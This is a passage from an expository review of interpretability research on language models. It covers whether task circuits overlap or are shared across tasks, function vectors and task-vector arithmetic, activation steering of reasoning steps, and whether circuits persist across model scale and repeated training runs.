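Component circuits were consistent across examples, but with EAP-IG, ablating another task's circuit did about as much damage as ablating the task's own. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their task, but few neurons recurred across its examples. Both findings held when ablation replaced outputs with their averages instead of zero.

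With EAP-IG, the component circuits of different tasks had an average pairwise Jaccard index of 0.56. Neuron circuits hardly overlapped, except for those of the two ARC tasks.

Much of the overlap between component circuits comes from MLP blocks. In Gemma 2 2B, the addition circuit contained 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks and no attention heads. Any other circuit with 24 MLP blocks would share at least 22 of them, which gives an index of at least 0.85 whatever the tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit contained all 28 MLP blocks and a similar number of attention heads.

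Switching off that much of a model would probably ruin almost any task, so a specificity gap near zero is unsurprising. The random controls don't help much in the Gemma case, because only two MLP blocks remain outside the circuit. The neuron circuits were far smaller, averaging about 2,200 of 240,000 neurons (less than 1%) in Gemma 2 2B. The difference in specificity may therefore come partly from how much of the model each ablation removed, and not just from whether it targeted components or neurons. Very small component circuits were sometimes specific. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific in most models.

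They also divided each pair of component circuits into a shared part and two exclusive parts, this time counting only components that appeared in every example's circuit. Ablating the shared part did the most damage on every task except addition. For the other five tasks, ablating the components exclusive to one task's circuit damaged other tasks at least as much as that task. Addition, at least, had components of its own, since ablating its exclusive components removed 95% of accuracy on addition but 25% on the other tasks.

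### Why so few neurons recur

A follow-up experiment on the names task suggests that low recurrence among neurons may have an explanation other than the model solving each example differently. Li and Subramani repeated their tests in Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%, but ablating the most important features for each example cut the probability of the correct name by a factor of at least 160,000.

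Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. A network can therefore use different units for different content while following the same procedure. Similarly, different angles can activate different neurons in a recurrent network's ring attractor, even though the mechanism is the same.

In OLMo-2-1B, components recurred across tasks most in copies of the model saved early in pretraining, which were still near chance on most of the tasks, so high recurrence isn't a sign of competence.

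### Two methods find different circuits

The circuit also depends on the method used to find it. For the same task, the component circuits found by EAP-IG and RelP had an average overlap of only 0.23. Circuits for different tasks overlapped more when the same method found them, by 0.56 for EAP-IG and about 0.38 for RelP. Changing the method thus altered the circuit more than changing the task did, and overlap scores from different methods can't be compared directly.

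Li and Subramani argue that earlier studies of overlap, including the one by Merullo and colleagues, could not distinguish a shared algorithm from components that every task needs. The presence of mover heads in the capital-city task partly supports this objection. But Merullo and colleagues compared mainly attention heads, so MLP blocks did not inflate their overlap score of 0.78. Their comparison tasks also showed low overlap, and they correctly predicted how an intervention on one set of heads would affect another. Li and Subramani's results are stronger evidence against inferring a shared algorithm from overlap alone than against the conclusion Merullo and colleagues reached.

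### The same facts with a different question

Even if two tasks use the same head, it may have a different effect in each. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) tested this by keeping the facts in a prompt fixed and changing only the question. Each prompt stated whether there were connections from A to B, from B to C, and directly from A to C. One question asked whether both steps of the path from A to C through B were present, and the other asked about the direct connection.

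In each of five models, they selected an early, a middle and a late attention head, and a later point in the residual stream. They shifted a head's output up and down by two standard deviations along a fixed direction and measured the response further on:

influence of *i* on *j* = (zⱼ⁺ − zⱼ⁻) / 4,

where zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻ are the responses at *j* to the upward and downward shifts, also in standard deviations. In the smallest model, switching from the path question to the direct one more than doubled the early head's influence on the late head, from 0.011 to 0.024. Its influence on the middle head went from −0.015 to almost zero.

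Mohapatra and Bassett also measured each site's importance by replacing its activity with its average and checking how much worse the answer got. They report that the pattern of influence changed more between tasks than the pattern of importance. This result depends on including the point in the residual stream, which dominated the importance measure. With the three heads alone, the comparison was inconclusive.

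A further experiment helps clarify what shared heads do. Mohapatra and Bassett asked Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B whether "Fact 1" or "Fact 2" described a connection that was present. They computed the average difference between the activations for the two questions, then added or subtracted it at an early layer, leaving the written question unchanged. Both models switched to the other question's answer on all 512 prompts where the answers differed, and kept the correct answer on all 512 where the answers were the same. Random edits of the same size changed no answers.

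The edit also changed which fact the heads responded to. The table shows the mean squared change in the output of Gemma's late head when one fact changed from absent to present. The written question was "Fact 1".

| Fact that changed | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Fact 1 | 16.4 | 0.14 |
| Fact 2 | 0.21 | 16.7 |

The two rows are nearly mirror images. The head may do the same job throughout, responding to whichever fact the question asks about, while the edit changes only which fact that is. This would be much closer to combination by a rule than to a separate function for every question. But neither the middle nor the late head determines the answer alone. Restoring either head's original output while the edit was in place undid less than 2% of the edit's effect on the answer.

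The connections between heads may also change. Mohapatra and Bassett used small shifts in the middle head to estimate a linear map that predicts the late head's response, once with the edit and once without it. Using the map for the current condition instead of the average of the two reduced prediction error by 53.6% in Gemma but only 5.0% in Qwen, so the relationship between these two heads depended heavily on the task in Gemma and much less in Qwen. They estimated and tested each map on the same prompt, so the result does not show that such maps can predict responses to new prompts.

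### The same task in a different format

The reverse test keeps the task and changes the prompt. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites work by Nainani and colleagues in which the names circuit carried over to reworded prompts, with some additional connections. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Zhuonan Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) made a larger change, comparing instructions, such as "The capital city of Japan is", with examples, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". (The Yang of the 20-task networks is Guangyu Robert Yang.)

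Yang and colleagues converted each attention head's output into the words it would make most likely if the model read it out directly. Some heads, which they call lexical task heads, produced words that described the task instead of answering it. One head produced words such as "cities" when the task was to name a capital. Across 17 simple tasks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads were common to both prompting styles.

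The criterion for these heads is loose, since a head qualifies if any of its top ten words appears on a list of terms for the task on at least 10% of prompts. Patching gives better evidence that the heads have the same function in both prompt styles. Yang and colleagues averaged the heads' outputs on instructions or examples, then inserted scaled versions into prompts such as "Japan:", which don't specify a task. Outputs from either style improved accuracy by similar amounts. Outputs from a related task, such as naming Japan's currency, did not, even though related tasks shared some of the same heads.

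This control matters because a shared head can carry different information in different tasks. The head that produced "cities" when the task was to name a capital produced "companies" when the task was to name a product's manufacturer. In both tasks, it indicated what kind of answer to give. An overlap score would count the head as shared, but it would not show that the head's role stayed the same while its content changed.

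The same heads may explain some failures. Given the examples "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea" and then "Bluesmobile", the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". The second example is ambiguous because North Korea could be the missile's producer or its country of origin. Such examples weakened the heads for naming producers and strengthened those for naming countries. In other failed prompts, boosting the right heads corrected some answers.

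Yang and colleagues also tried tasks with two steps, such as finding the country a park is in and then that country's capital. Activating the heads for both steps recovered 12% to 50% of performance, depending on the task. This suggests that the representations of simple tasks contribute to compound ones, though the pretraining data may have included the same combinations.

Lexical task heads are only part of the mechanism, and their contribution to performance on the 17 simple tasks ranged from about 10% to 90%. Earlier work on function vectors, another way models represent tasks, found that instructions and examples rely on mostly different heads. A model can therefore use some components for both formats and others for only one.

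### Shared computation or general-purpose machinery?

In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components (14 MLP blocks and three attention heads) that belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. One head gave nearly eight times as much attention to the token marking the beginning of the text as to the body of the prompt. Such a head could be necessary for every task without performing a step of any of them. Another head attended to the digits in addition, the truth values in logic and the names in the names task. This head seems more likely to perform a reusable step, reading a problem's inputs, but attention patterns alone can't confirm that it does.

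A better test would use at least three tasks of similar difficulty, two that need the proposed step and one that doesn't. Damaging the relevant components should impair the first two tasks but not the third. Without the third task, the experimenter can't rule out that every task needs those components. Li and Subramani included unrelated tasks but did not design pairs around a known common step, so their results are better evidence of a lack of specificity than of which computations are shared.

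The tasks should also require different kinds of answer. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, heads selected on symbolic problems also affected answers to versions written in ordinary language. Both versions required a yes-or-no answer, so the shared heads might weigh the evidence or just help to produce "yes" or "no". Li and Subramani's tasks have a similar problem. The circuits found with RelP for the colour questions overlapped strongly with those for the science questions, but both sets of questions were multiple choice.

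Separating shared from specialised components also requires more than one search. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, studied a common mistake in which a model copies an irrelevant answer from earlier in the prompt. For instance, "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is" makes "Tokyo" more likely as the next word. For each of 19 relations, such as country and capital, they searched Llama-3.1-8B for the 80 heads whose removal best reduced the effect. They measured success by

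recovery = (margin after ablation − margin before ablation) / margin lost to the distractor,

where the margin is the model's preference for the right answer over the distractor. A recovery of 1 means that ablation exactly cancelled the distractor's effect.

| Heads removed | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| Found by searching all relations together | 1.46 |
| Found by searching the tested relation alone | 1.40 |
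| Found by searching a family of similar relations | 1.31 |
| The family's best heads, excluding the set for all relations | 0.96 |
| Heads that the separate searches rarely found | 0.08 |

The separate searches repeatedly found many of the same heads, so a researcher who studied only one relation could have mistaken shared heads for specialised ones. There was still some specialisation, because heads found on one relation worked best on that relation, less well on others in the same family, and worst on unrelated relations. Zheng and Shi therefore describe each set of heads as a mixture of shared, family-specific and relation-specific parts. Every prompt had the same two-sentence form, so the shared part might be a general mechanism for copying from earlier text.

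Even when two tasks share a component, its output may mean different things in each. One test is to insert the component's output from one task into the other and check for the specific change expected if the proposed computation is correct. The control should be an output from a similar task that lacks the relevant information, as in the comparison between capitals and currencies. Predicting an effect in advance is a more demanding test, and Merullo and colleagues came closest to it when they used the names circuit to predict how inhibition heads would redirect mover heads in the colours task.

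## Can the steps of a task be added together as vectors?

Zhuonan Yang's team got a model to name capitals by inserting the averaged outputs of a few attention heads into a prompt that did not specify a task. Interventions like this date from 2023 and suggest a simple test of composition: add a vector that makes a model carry out step A to one that makes it carry out step B, and see whether the model carries out both together. This sometimes works, but the model may still combine steps differently when nobody intervenes.

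### Extracting a function vector

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt, such as "hot → cold, up → down, dark →". Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether the model compresses the examples into a single vector. They gave it examples followed by an irrelevant query and saved the activation at the last arrow in a middle layer. They then gave it a new query without examples and replaced the activation at the arrow with the saved one. On 18 simple tasks, the models kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they had with examples. The vector could also override conflicting examples in the prompt. When the prompt showed how to pick the last item of a list and the vector came from examples of picking the first, the model picked the first item 78% of the time.

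Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built their vectors from selected attention heads:

1. For each head *h*, average its output at the last token over many prompts for task *t*. Call this ā_h(t).
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer demonstrate the task. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1 and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
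3. Average these effects over many tasks and keep the set A of heads with the largest ones. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, this was 10 heads out of 448.
4. Add up their average outputs:

v_t = Σ_{h∈A} ā_h(t).

The experimenter adds this function vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. On six tasks, including antonyms and capitals, this raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Both results count only queries that the model could answer when given ten examples.

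The vector does more than favour a set of likely answers. Todd and colleagues constructed another vector that made the same 100 words most likely, but it produced the right antonym only 4.8% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the original. Adding a function vector in a late layer also had little effect, so later layers have to process it for it to work. However, *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors failed to make Gemma 3 models perform tasks without examples in the prompt.

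### Adding and subtracting tasks

Todd and colleagues also tried the kind of arithmetic that had worked with rule inputs in recurrent networks. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", a model might copy the first country, copy the last, or name the capital of either. They built a vector for the last country's capital from the other three tasks:

last capital ≈ first capital + (last copy − first copy).

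They tested eight such combinations in GPT-J. The table shows its accuracy on four of them.

| What to do with the last item | With ten examples | Vector extracted from the task itself | Vector built by arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise its first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Name its capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Put it in the past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Translate it into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

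The composed vector beat the directly extracted one on seven of the eight tasks, and beat prompting with ten examples on three. But on several tasks, both vectors recovered only a small part of the model's performance with examples. Todd and colleagues suggest that composition may work because models use separate mechanisms to select a word and to transform it.

These combinations are also easier to represent as a sum because the order of their steps doesn't matter. Translating every item in a list and then taking the last gives the same answer as taking the last item and translating it. Order does matter for other steps. For example, adding 100 to 922 and then doubling gives 2,044, while doubling first and then adding 100 gives 1,944. A sum of vectors cannot specify the order by itself, just as it cannot distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John".

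*Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention* (2025) describes a test in which a model finds a word's antonym and then translates that antonym into French, so the second step uses the result of the first. The sum of two trained vectors performed competitively, though a vector optimised on ten examples of the combined task did better. Here too, doing the steps in either order usually gives the same answer.

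### Finding the steps in a reasoning trace

Function vectors require prompts that demonstrate one known task. But when a model writes out a long solution, nobody has listed the steps or marked where each one occurs. In *AlgoTrace*, Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2026) looked for steps by clustering the model's activations. Their main example was the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. They also used logic puzzles (3-SAT), problems from the AIME mathematics competition, and route-finding problems on graphs.

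They started from solutions written by Microsoft's Phi-4 and by Phi-4-Reasoning, a version fine-tuned for reasoning. They took each token's activation vector in layer 17 of Phi-4 and sorted the vectors into 50 clusters with k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest cluster centre. They labelled the clusters by reading the tokens in context, and checked their labels against those of GPT-4o, which was given 50 sample tokens from each cluster with 15 tokens on either side. One cluster was active where the model chose the nearest city, another just before it proposed a new path, and another just before it added up distances. Of 46 clusters from the salesperson problem, eight seemed to reflect punctuation, labels or other features of the text instead of steps in the solution.

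The researchers then computed a vector for each cluster *c*:

v_c = (1/35) Σ_{h∈A} (average output of head *h* over the tokens in cluster *c*).

Here A contains the 35 heads, out of 1,600, that mattered most on Todd and colleagues' six simple tasks. During a new solution, they added αv_c to the residual stream, where α sets the strength, and looked for a sign of the step in the model's behaviour. For the nearest-neighbour vector, they measured the proportion of proposed paths that always go to the closest unvisited city, and for the path-generation vector, the number of different valid paths.

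### How much do the vectors change?

The nearest-neighbour vector raised the proportion of nearest-neighbour paths by up to 56.1% relative to the baseline, and the path-generation vector raised the number of paths by up to 143.9%. Each figure is the maximum over six layers and all the positive strengths tried, so it overstates the typical effect. Lippl and colleagues also report three tests with less favourable results.

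| Vector | Hallmark | Best setting | Layer 17, strength 1.25 | Added just before the output | Rebuilt from its top 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Proportion of nearest-neighbour paths | +56.1% | +0.7% | +22.9% | +21.1% |
| Generate path | Number of different paths | +143.9% | +58.4% | +70.0% | +62.0% |
| Compute distance | Tokens before the first distance calculation | −86.5% | −85.9% | −41.7% | −71.9% |
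| Final answer | Tokens before the final answer | −81.5% | −60.5% | −18.0% | −16.2% |
| Compare or verify, first cluster | Number of comparison words | +1,103.7% | +30.5% | +43.9% | +2,458.5% |
| Compare or verify, second cluster | Number of verification words | +706.5% | −26.1% | +190.2% | +71.7% |

At a fixed layer and strength, the effect of the nearest-neighbour vector almost disappeared. Lippl and colleagues explain that this vector works better in slightly earlier layers, and call it the only exception. But the second verification vector also failed at this setting, making verification words less common.

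The last two columns test whether a vector merely makes certain words more likely. A vector added just before the output can only promote particular tokens, because no later layer processes it. Adding the vectors there produced roughly half of the path-generation effect and two-fifths of the nearest-neighbour effect. The rest depended on later layers, as one would expect if the vectors trigger a procedure. It is less clear that the first comparison vector triggers one, because a substitute built only from its top 100 tokens had more than twice the effect.

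The vectors were fairly selective. At its best setting, the nearest-neighbour vector slightly reduced the number of paths, while the path-generation vector reduced the proportion of nearest-neighbour paths by 41.4%. Strong injections could also keep the model from completing other parts of the solution. At the setting that brought distance calculations forward the most, the model generated no valid paths. The researchers stopped generation after about 500 tokens, often too early for a complete answer, so these results show that the vectors change what the model writes, but not that they help it solve more problems.

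### The last node and the higher reward

For their addition test, Lippl and colleagues used two simpler tasks. One was to return the last node of a path, so "T-P-Q-V" gives V. The other was to return the node with the higher reward, so "M:100 vs S:44" gives M. The combined task used prompts like this:

- Path 1 is B-O-Q-D-A, with rewards A:65 and Y:75.
- Path 2 is C-W-V, with rewards V:15 and Y:45.

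The model has to return the end node with the higher reward, which is A. Y has a reward of 75 but is not on either path.

Llama-3-8B could do the combined task only when the prompt included examples. Without examples, adding either vector alone improved its performance, and adding their sum raised it nearly to the level reached with examples. The team tried every layer and used the one with the largest effect. They repeated the test in Phi-4, Phi-4-Reasoning and several Qwen models, and adding the vectors worked in some but not others. They suggest that different models may implement composition differently.

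The success in Llama is good evidence that two separately extracted vectors can be useful together, but it does not establish that the model first finds the end nodes and then compares their rewards. For example, the first vector could give every end node one point, and the second could give every node a hundredth of its reward. A would score 1.65, V would score 1.15 and Y would score at most 0.75. Since no reward exceeds 100, this scoring always picks the right node, even though neither step uses the other's result. A stricter test would use steps that can't be done in parallel, such as adding 100 and then doubling.

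Style is an easier case, because a model can apply several attributes at once without any of them depending on another. An answer can be both short and in French, for example. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) tested adding vectors for language, conciseness and compliance with harmful requests, after earlier studies of vector addition had produced mixed results. Addition worked reliably once each vector had its own suitable layer and strength. Poor settings may therefore explain some of the failures in other studies, including those of Lippl and colleagues, but the result may not extend to task steps that depend on each other.

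### Moving vectors between tasks

Lippl and colleagues also tested whether a vector from one task works in another. They extracted vectors for "return the first node" and "return the last node" from short graph prompts. After Phi-4 had written out a path in a salesperson solution, they added one of the vectors in layer 17 and checked which node of that path the model mentioned first in the next 20 tokens. The first-node vector made the model mention the first node more often (p < 10⁻⁶), and the last-node vector did not (p = 0.74). For the last node, the pattern was reversed. This is strong evidence of transfer, because the two tasks look very different and each vector had its own predicted effect.

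The transfer from AIME was less specific. The team took four vectors from mathematics solutions, labelled as solving equations, verification, planning the final answer and spatial reasoning, and added them while Phi-4 worked on the salesperson problem. Each raised the proportion of nearest-neighbour paths by 2.8% to 6.2% and led to about one more unique path. All the increases were statistically significant. But the four differently labelled vectors had nearly the same effect, and there is no reason to expect a vector for solving equations to produce more nearest-neighbour paths. The vectors may share a general tendency to explore and check solutions, which would still be useful to transfer but would not amount to four distinct steps.

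### Do the vectors match the model's own activity?

Momennejad and Raileanu cite this work as evidence that reasoning in language models breaks down into reusable steps with a compositional geometry. (Momennejad is also an author of *AlgoTrace*.) This follows only if the added vectors resemble what the model uses by itself. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested this directly.

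The researchers began with a case where an edit clearly changes a value the model uses. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. Then, without changing the text, they edited the activation at the current state's token so that it encoded a different state. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for edits in random directions. When they changed the next move, the answer changed accordingly. The model was therefore applying a rule to whatever value the activation encoded, which is the strongest sense of composition.

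The results for function vectors looked different. Shih and colleagues took prompts with shuffled examples and tried to restore the task by intervening in one layer. The table gives the improvement as a share of the gain from restoring the model's normal activations in that layer and every later one.

| Intervention in one layer | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
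| The model's own activation from a correct prompt | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Function vector, scaled to the size of the natural change | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Function vector at its usual working strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |

At the strength where they worked, the vectors were 77 times as long as the natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. In Qwen, three other vectors of the same length, including one for a different task, worked at least as well as the intended one. In Llama, only the intended vector worked.

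The first row seems to conflict with Hendel and colleagues, who restored most of a task by replacing one activation. The choice of layer may explain the difference. Hendel and colleagues used the layer where replacement worked best, while Shih and colleagues used one where adding a function vector worked well. The model may not have finished representing the task by that layer. Shih and colleagues tested only one task and one layer in each model, and they acknowledge that the natural representation may be elsewhere or spread over several activations. Still, their result shows that a vector can induce a task without recreating the model's usual state at that point.

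A vector can also work without being the one the model uses. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five traits in two models and found that geometrically different vectors could produce the same behaviour. If many vectors can induce the same step, then getting the right result by adding the vectors for two steps is weak evidence of how the model represents either one.

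### One vector as one example

Another account of these vectors predicts where addition should break down. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that an inserted task vector acts like a single example, formed by blending the examples in the original prompt. In their simplified transformer, an example with input *x* and output *y* contributes a multiple of y(x · q) to the answer for a query *q*. Two separate examples would contribute

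y₁(x₁ · q) + y₂(x₂ · q).

If we add the two vectors together first, they act like one blended example and contribute

(y₁ + y₂)((x₁ + x₂) · q).

This answer lies along the direction y₁ + y₂ for every query, so the sum cannot do everything that two separate examples can. Dong and colleagues used the same reasoning to predict that task vectors would fail on certain one-to-one mappings that require more than one output direction. They confirmed the failure in full-sized language models, and improved performance on a range of tasks by inserting several vectors separately into prompts with examples. The equations describe a much simpler network than Llama-3-8B, whose later layers can process a sum nonlinearly, so they do not contradict the cases where addition worked in that model.

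### Through the intermediate answer or straight to the end

Models could also combine steps by carrying them out in successive layers, which can specify the order of the steps in a way that a sum of vectors cannot. *Internal Chain-of-Thought* (Zhipeng Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found evidence of this layering on 15 two-step tasks. The two steps depended on different depths of the network, and intermediate results became readable in a consistent order across layers.

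But models don't always go through the intermediate step. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, studied tasks of the form g(f(x)) and checked whether f(x) appeared when they converted each layer's activations into words. When Llama 3 (3B) had to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite appeared first. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, it often answered correctly without any readable trace of the director. Across all the tasks they analysed, 82% of examples showed either a clear intermediate answer or almost no trace of one.

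They also checked whether the intermediate answers affected the output. They took an activation from a run in which the model was translating a different word's opposite into German, and patched it into the Spanish run. This made the model more likely to give the other word's opposite in Spanish, so the activation carried an intermediate answer that the model could use. Such patches had less effect on examples with no readable intermediate answer, so the two groups differed causally. In the second group, the model might still represent the director in a form these methods miss.

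For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for one fixed vector that, added to the embedding of *x*, would give the output vector for g(f(x)). The better this worked, the less evidence there was of the intermediate answer f(x) inside the model (r² = 0.65, with similar results in four other models). Successful vector addition therefore suggested that the model was treating the two steps as one.

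Whether the model went through the intermediate answer was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22). Even when Llama 3 (3B) could do each step separately, it failed on 20% to 100% of the combinations, depending on the task. Khandelwal and Pavlick expect models that go through the intermediate answer to generalise better to new combinations, but they did not test this.

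## Do larger models solve tasks the same way as smaller ones?

Most of the circuits described so far come from models with eight billion parameters or fewer. How much they tell us about larger models depends on what carries over. In the names task, for example, a larger model could share the algorithm (find the repeated name, suppress it and copy the other one), the types of component (such as inhibition heads and mover heads) or the exact units (such as head 6 in layer 4). It could also have the same algorithm but different heads performing the steps, or the same types of head connected differently.

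A specific unit in one model has no obvious counterpart in a model of another size. Pythia-160M, a small language model, has 144 attention heads, while Pythia-1.4B has 384. Even in models of the same size, the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, because the layer adds up their outputs and the order doesn't matter. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes comparing components by what they do, when they emerge in training, how deep in the network they are, how they connect to other components, and which region of weight or activation space they occupy.

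### Pythia from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known comparison. The team looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and tracked performance in models with up to 12 billion. Pythia's developers had trained every size on the same 300 billion tokens and saved 154 copies of each model during training.

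| Task | Example | Expected continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Names | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" |
| Later year | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | Any number above 32 |
| Pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he" |
| Verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" |

For each saved copy of the model, they used EAP-IG to score the connections between components. They then kept the smallest set of high-scoring connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance when every other connection carried activations from a corrupted prompt.

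Models of different sizes learned the tasks after similar amounts of text. Above a certain size, extra parameters didn't speed up learning, and on the names task the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned more slowly than those with 410 million to 2.8 billion. The relevant types of attention head also appeared at similar times. Induction heads, which predict B after A if "A B" appeared earlier in the text, emerged in most models soon after 2 billion tokens. Successor heads, which promote the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", emerged at about the same time. Mover heads followed between 2 and 8 billion tokens, as the models improved on the names task or just before. One possible reason is that all the models were trained on the same text, so they had been exposed to each pattern equally often.

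The functions of individual heads were less stable, though performance stayed steady as they changed. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a mover head after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main successor head lost that function towards the end of training, just as a head in the last layer took it up.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues worked out how the finished Pythia-160M solved the names task. They then measured how much the task depended on each link in that circuit, at other points in training and in larger models:

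score = effect of ablating the expected heads / effect of ablating every component that could act through the same link.

In the score for the link from inhibition heads to mover heads, for example, the denominator is the effect of ablating all the heads before the mover heads. Scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. They didn't shift dramatically when individual heads changed function. The model sizes differed slightly. For instance, the larger models used heads that detect duplicate words, while Pythia-160M relied on induction heads for that step.

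This is good evidence that the main steps persisted, but a score of 50% means that components outside the description account for half of the effect. The researchers also looked for only one known algorithm, so they could have missed a second one that larger models run alongside it. They traced the algorithm itself only on the names task, and they warn that models may solve harder tasks, which small models cannot do at all, in more varied ways.

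Larger models had larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of components in the circuit was 0.6 for pronouns, 0.72 for names and verb agreement, and 0.9 for later years. But circuits can shrink as a share of the model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits for another task kept 29% to 32% of the connections in Pythia-70M but only about 3% in Pythia-1.4B. The larger model's circuits still have several times as many connections, because the number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components, and Pythia-1.4B has about 57 times as many possible connections as Pythia-70M.

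### Newer models and other families

Later studies have mostly confirmed that the same types of component recur across models, but they agree less on how models combine them. In nine training runs at each of four Pythia sizes, Trott examined attention heads that attend to the previous token. These heads emerged at around 2 billion training tokens in all four sizes, although somewhat earlier and more steeply in the larger models. Their positions in the network varied considerably more than their timing. Trott measured where the heads attended but did not test what the models used them for.

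*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compared three models of about a billion parameters with different architectures. All three formed previous-token heads and induction heads within the first 2% of training, but they used different circuits for tasks that combine several steps. A circuit found in one model family may therefore tell us little about the circuits in another, even when both contain the same kinds of head.

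In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that architecture matters more than size. He ablated attention heads in three Pythia and three Qwen2.5 models, starting with the heads whose removal did the most damage, and counted how many ablations it took to reduce performance by 80%.

| Task | Pythia: 160M, 1.4B, 6.9B | Qwen2.5: 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
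| Repeating random sequences | over 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Recalling facts known to every model in the family | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

The difference between families is much larger than any consistent effect of size, but the ablation counts aren't quite comparable. In Qwen2.5, six or seven heads share the weights that determine what they copy, so one ablation can disable the whole group, while in Pythia it disables a single head. The text also says that factual recall in the smallest Qwen model needs eight ablations, not one. Venkatesh acknowledges that the families differ in training data as well as architecture.

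In the Qwen family, the most important head for the names task was in the last layer of the 0.5-billion-parameter model but in the first layer of the two larger models. The larger models also depended on their first layer for recalling facts, so the ablation probably disrupted something they need for reading any prompt. The change in the head's location is therefore not enough to conclude that they had adopted a new strategy for names.

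Model size can also affect how a model arrives at a strategy. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) compared a model the size of GPT-2 small (86 million parameters) with one of only 0.5 million on a task involving the abstract patterns ABA and ABB. With a vocabulary of 50 items, the larger model first solved the task through statistical associations and later developed a symbolic mechanism. The smaller model developed the symbolic mechanism directly, but needed more training to do so. The proposed explanation is that the smaller model lacked the capacity for the statistical solution. The two models would therefore seem to use different strategies if compared when each first solved the task, but the same strategy if compared at the end of training.

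### Training the same model again

Differences between model sizes mean little unless we know how much models of the same size differ from each other. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by adding 45 training runs to the Pythia family, for a total of ten at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. The runs differed in their initial weights and in the order of the training text.

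Average accuracy was similar across runs, except for two runs of the largest model that had sudden spikes in their training loss. Probes for seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech and sentiment, also improved in a similar way in every run and at every model size.

The runs agreed less on individual questions. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

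Agreement between runs, measured by kappa, settled at about 0.5 on two sets of science questions. For a question with four equally popular answers, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer 62.5% of the time. Two models can therefore have the same size, training text and average score and still disagree on more than a third of questions. These measures don't identify the algorithms the models use, but they give a baseline for comparing models of different sizes. If a small model and a large one disagree about this often, the disagreement may have nothing to do with size.

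Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared individual attention heads across training runs. They trained 26 versions of a GPT-style model, with 2 to 12 layers, and repeated each training run 5 or 50 times. For each head in one run, they found the head in the same layer of another run with the most similar attention pattern, then averaged these similarities over the other runs. In a model with eight layers, the average was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were the least stable, and this was more pronounced in deeper models. A training method that keeps weights small made the heads considerably more stable, and the residual stream was more stable than the heads throughout.

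These scores may overstate how many units are shared, because several heads in one run can match the same head in another. Two heads can also attend to the same words but write different information into the residual stream. But a low score doesn't show that the algorithm changed, since models can divide the same work differently among their heads.

### Two ways to add on a clock

In very small networks, researchers can compare the algorithms directly. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on modular addition, in which sums wrap round to 0 at 59. Many of the networks placed the numbers on circles, each at an angle proportional to its value, but they used the circles in two ways.

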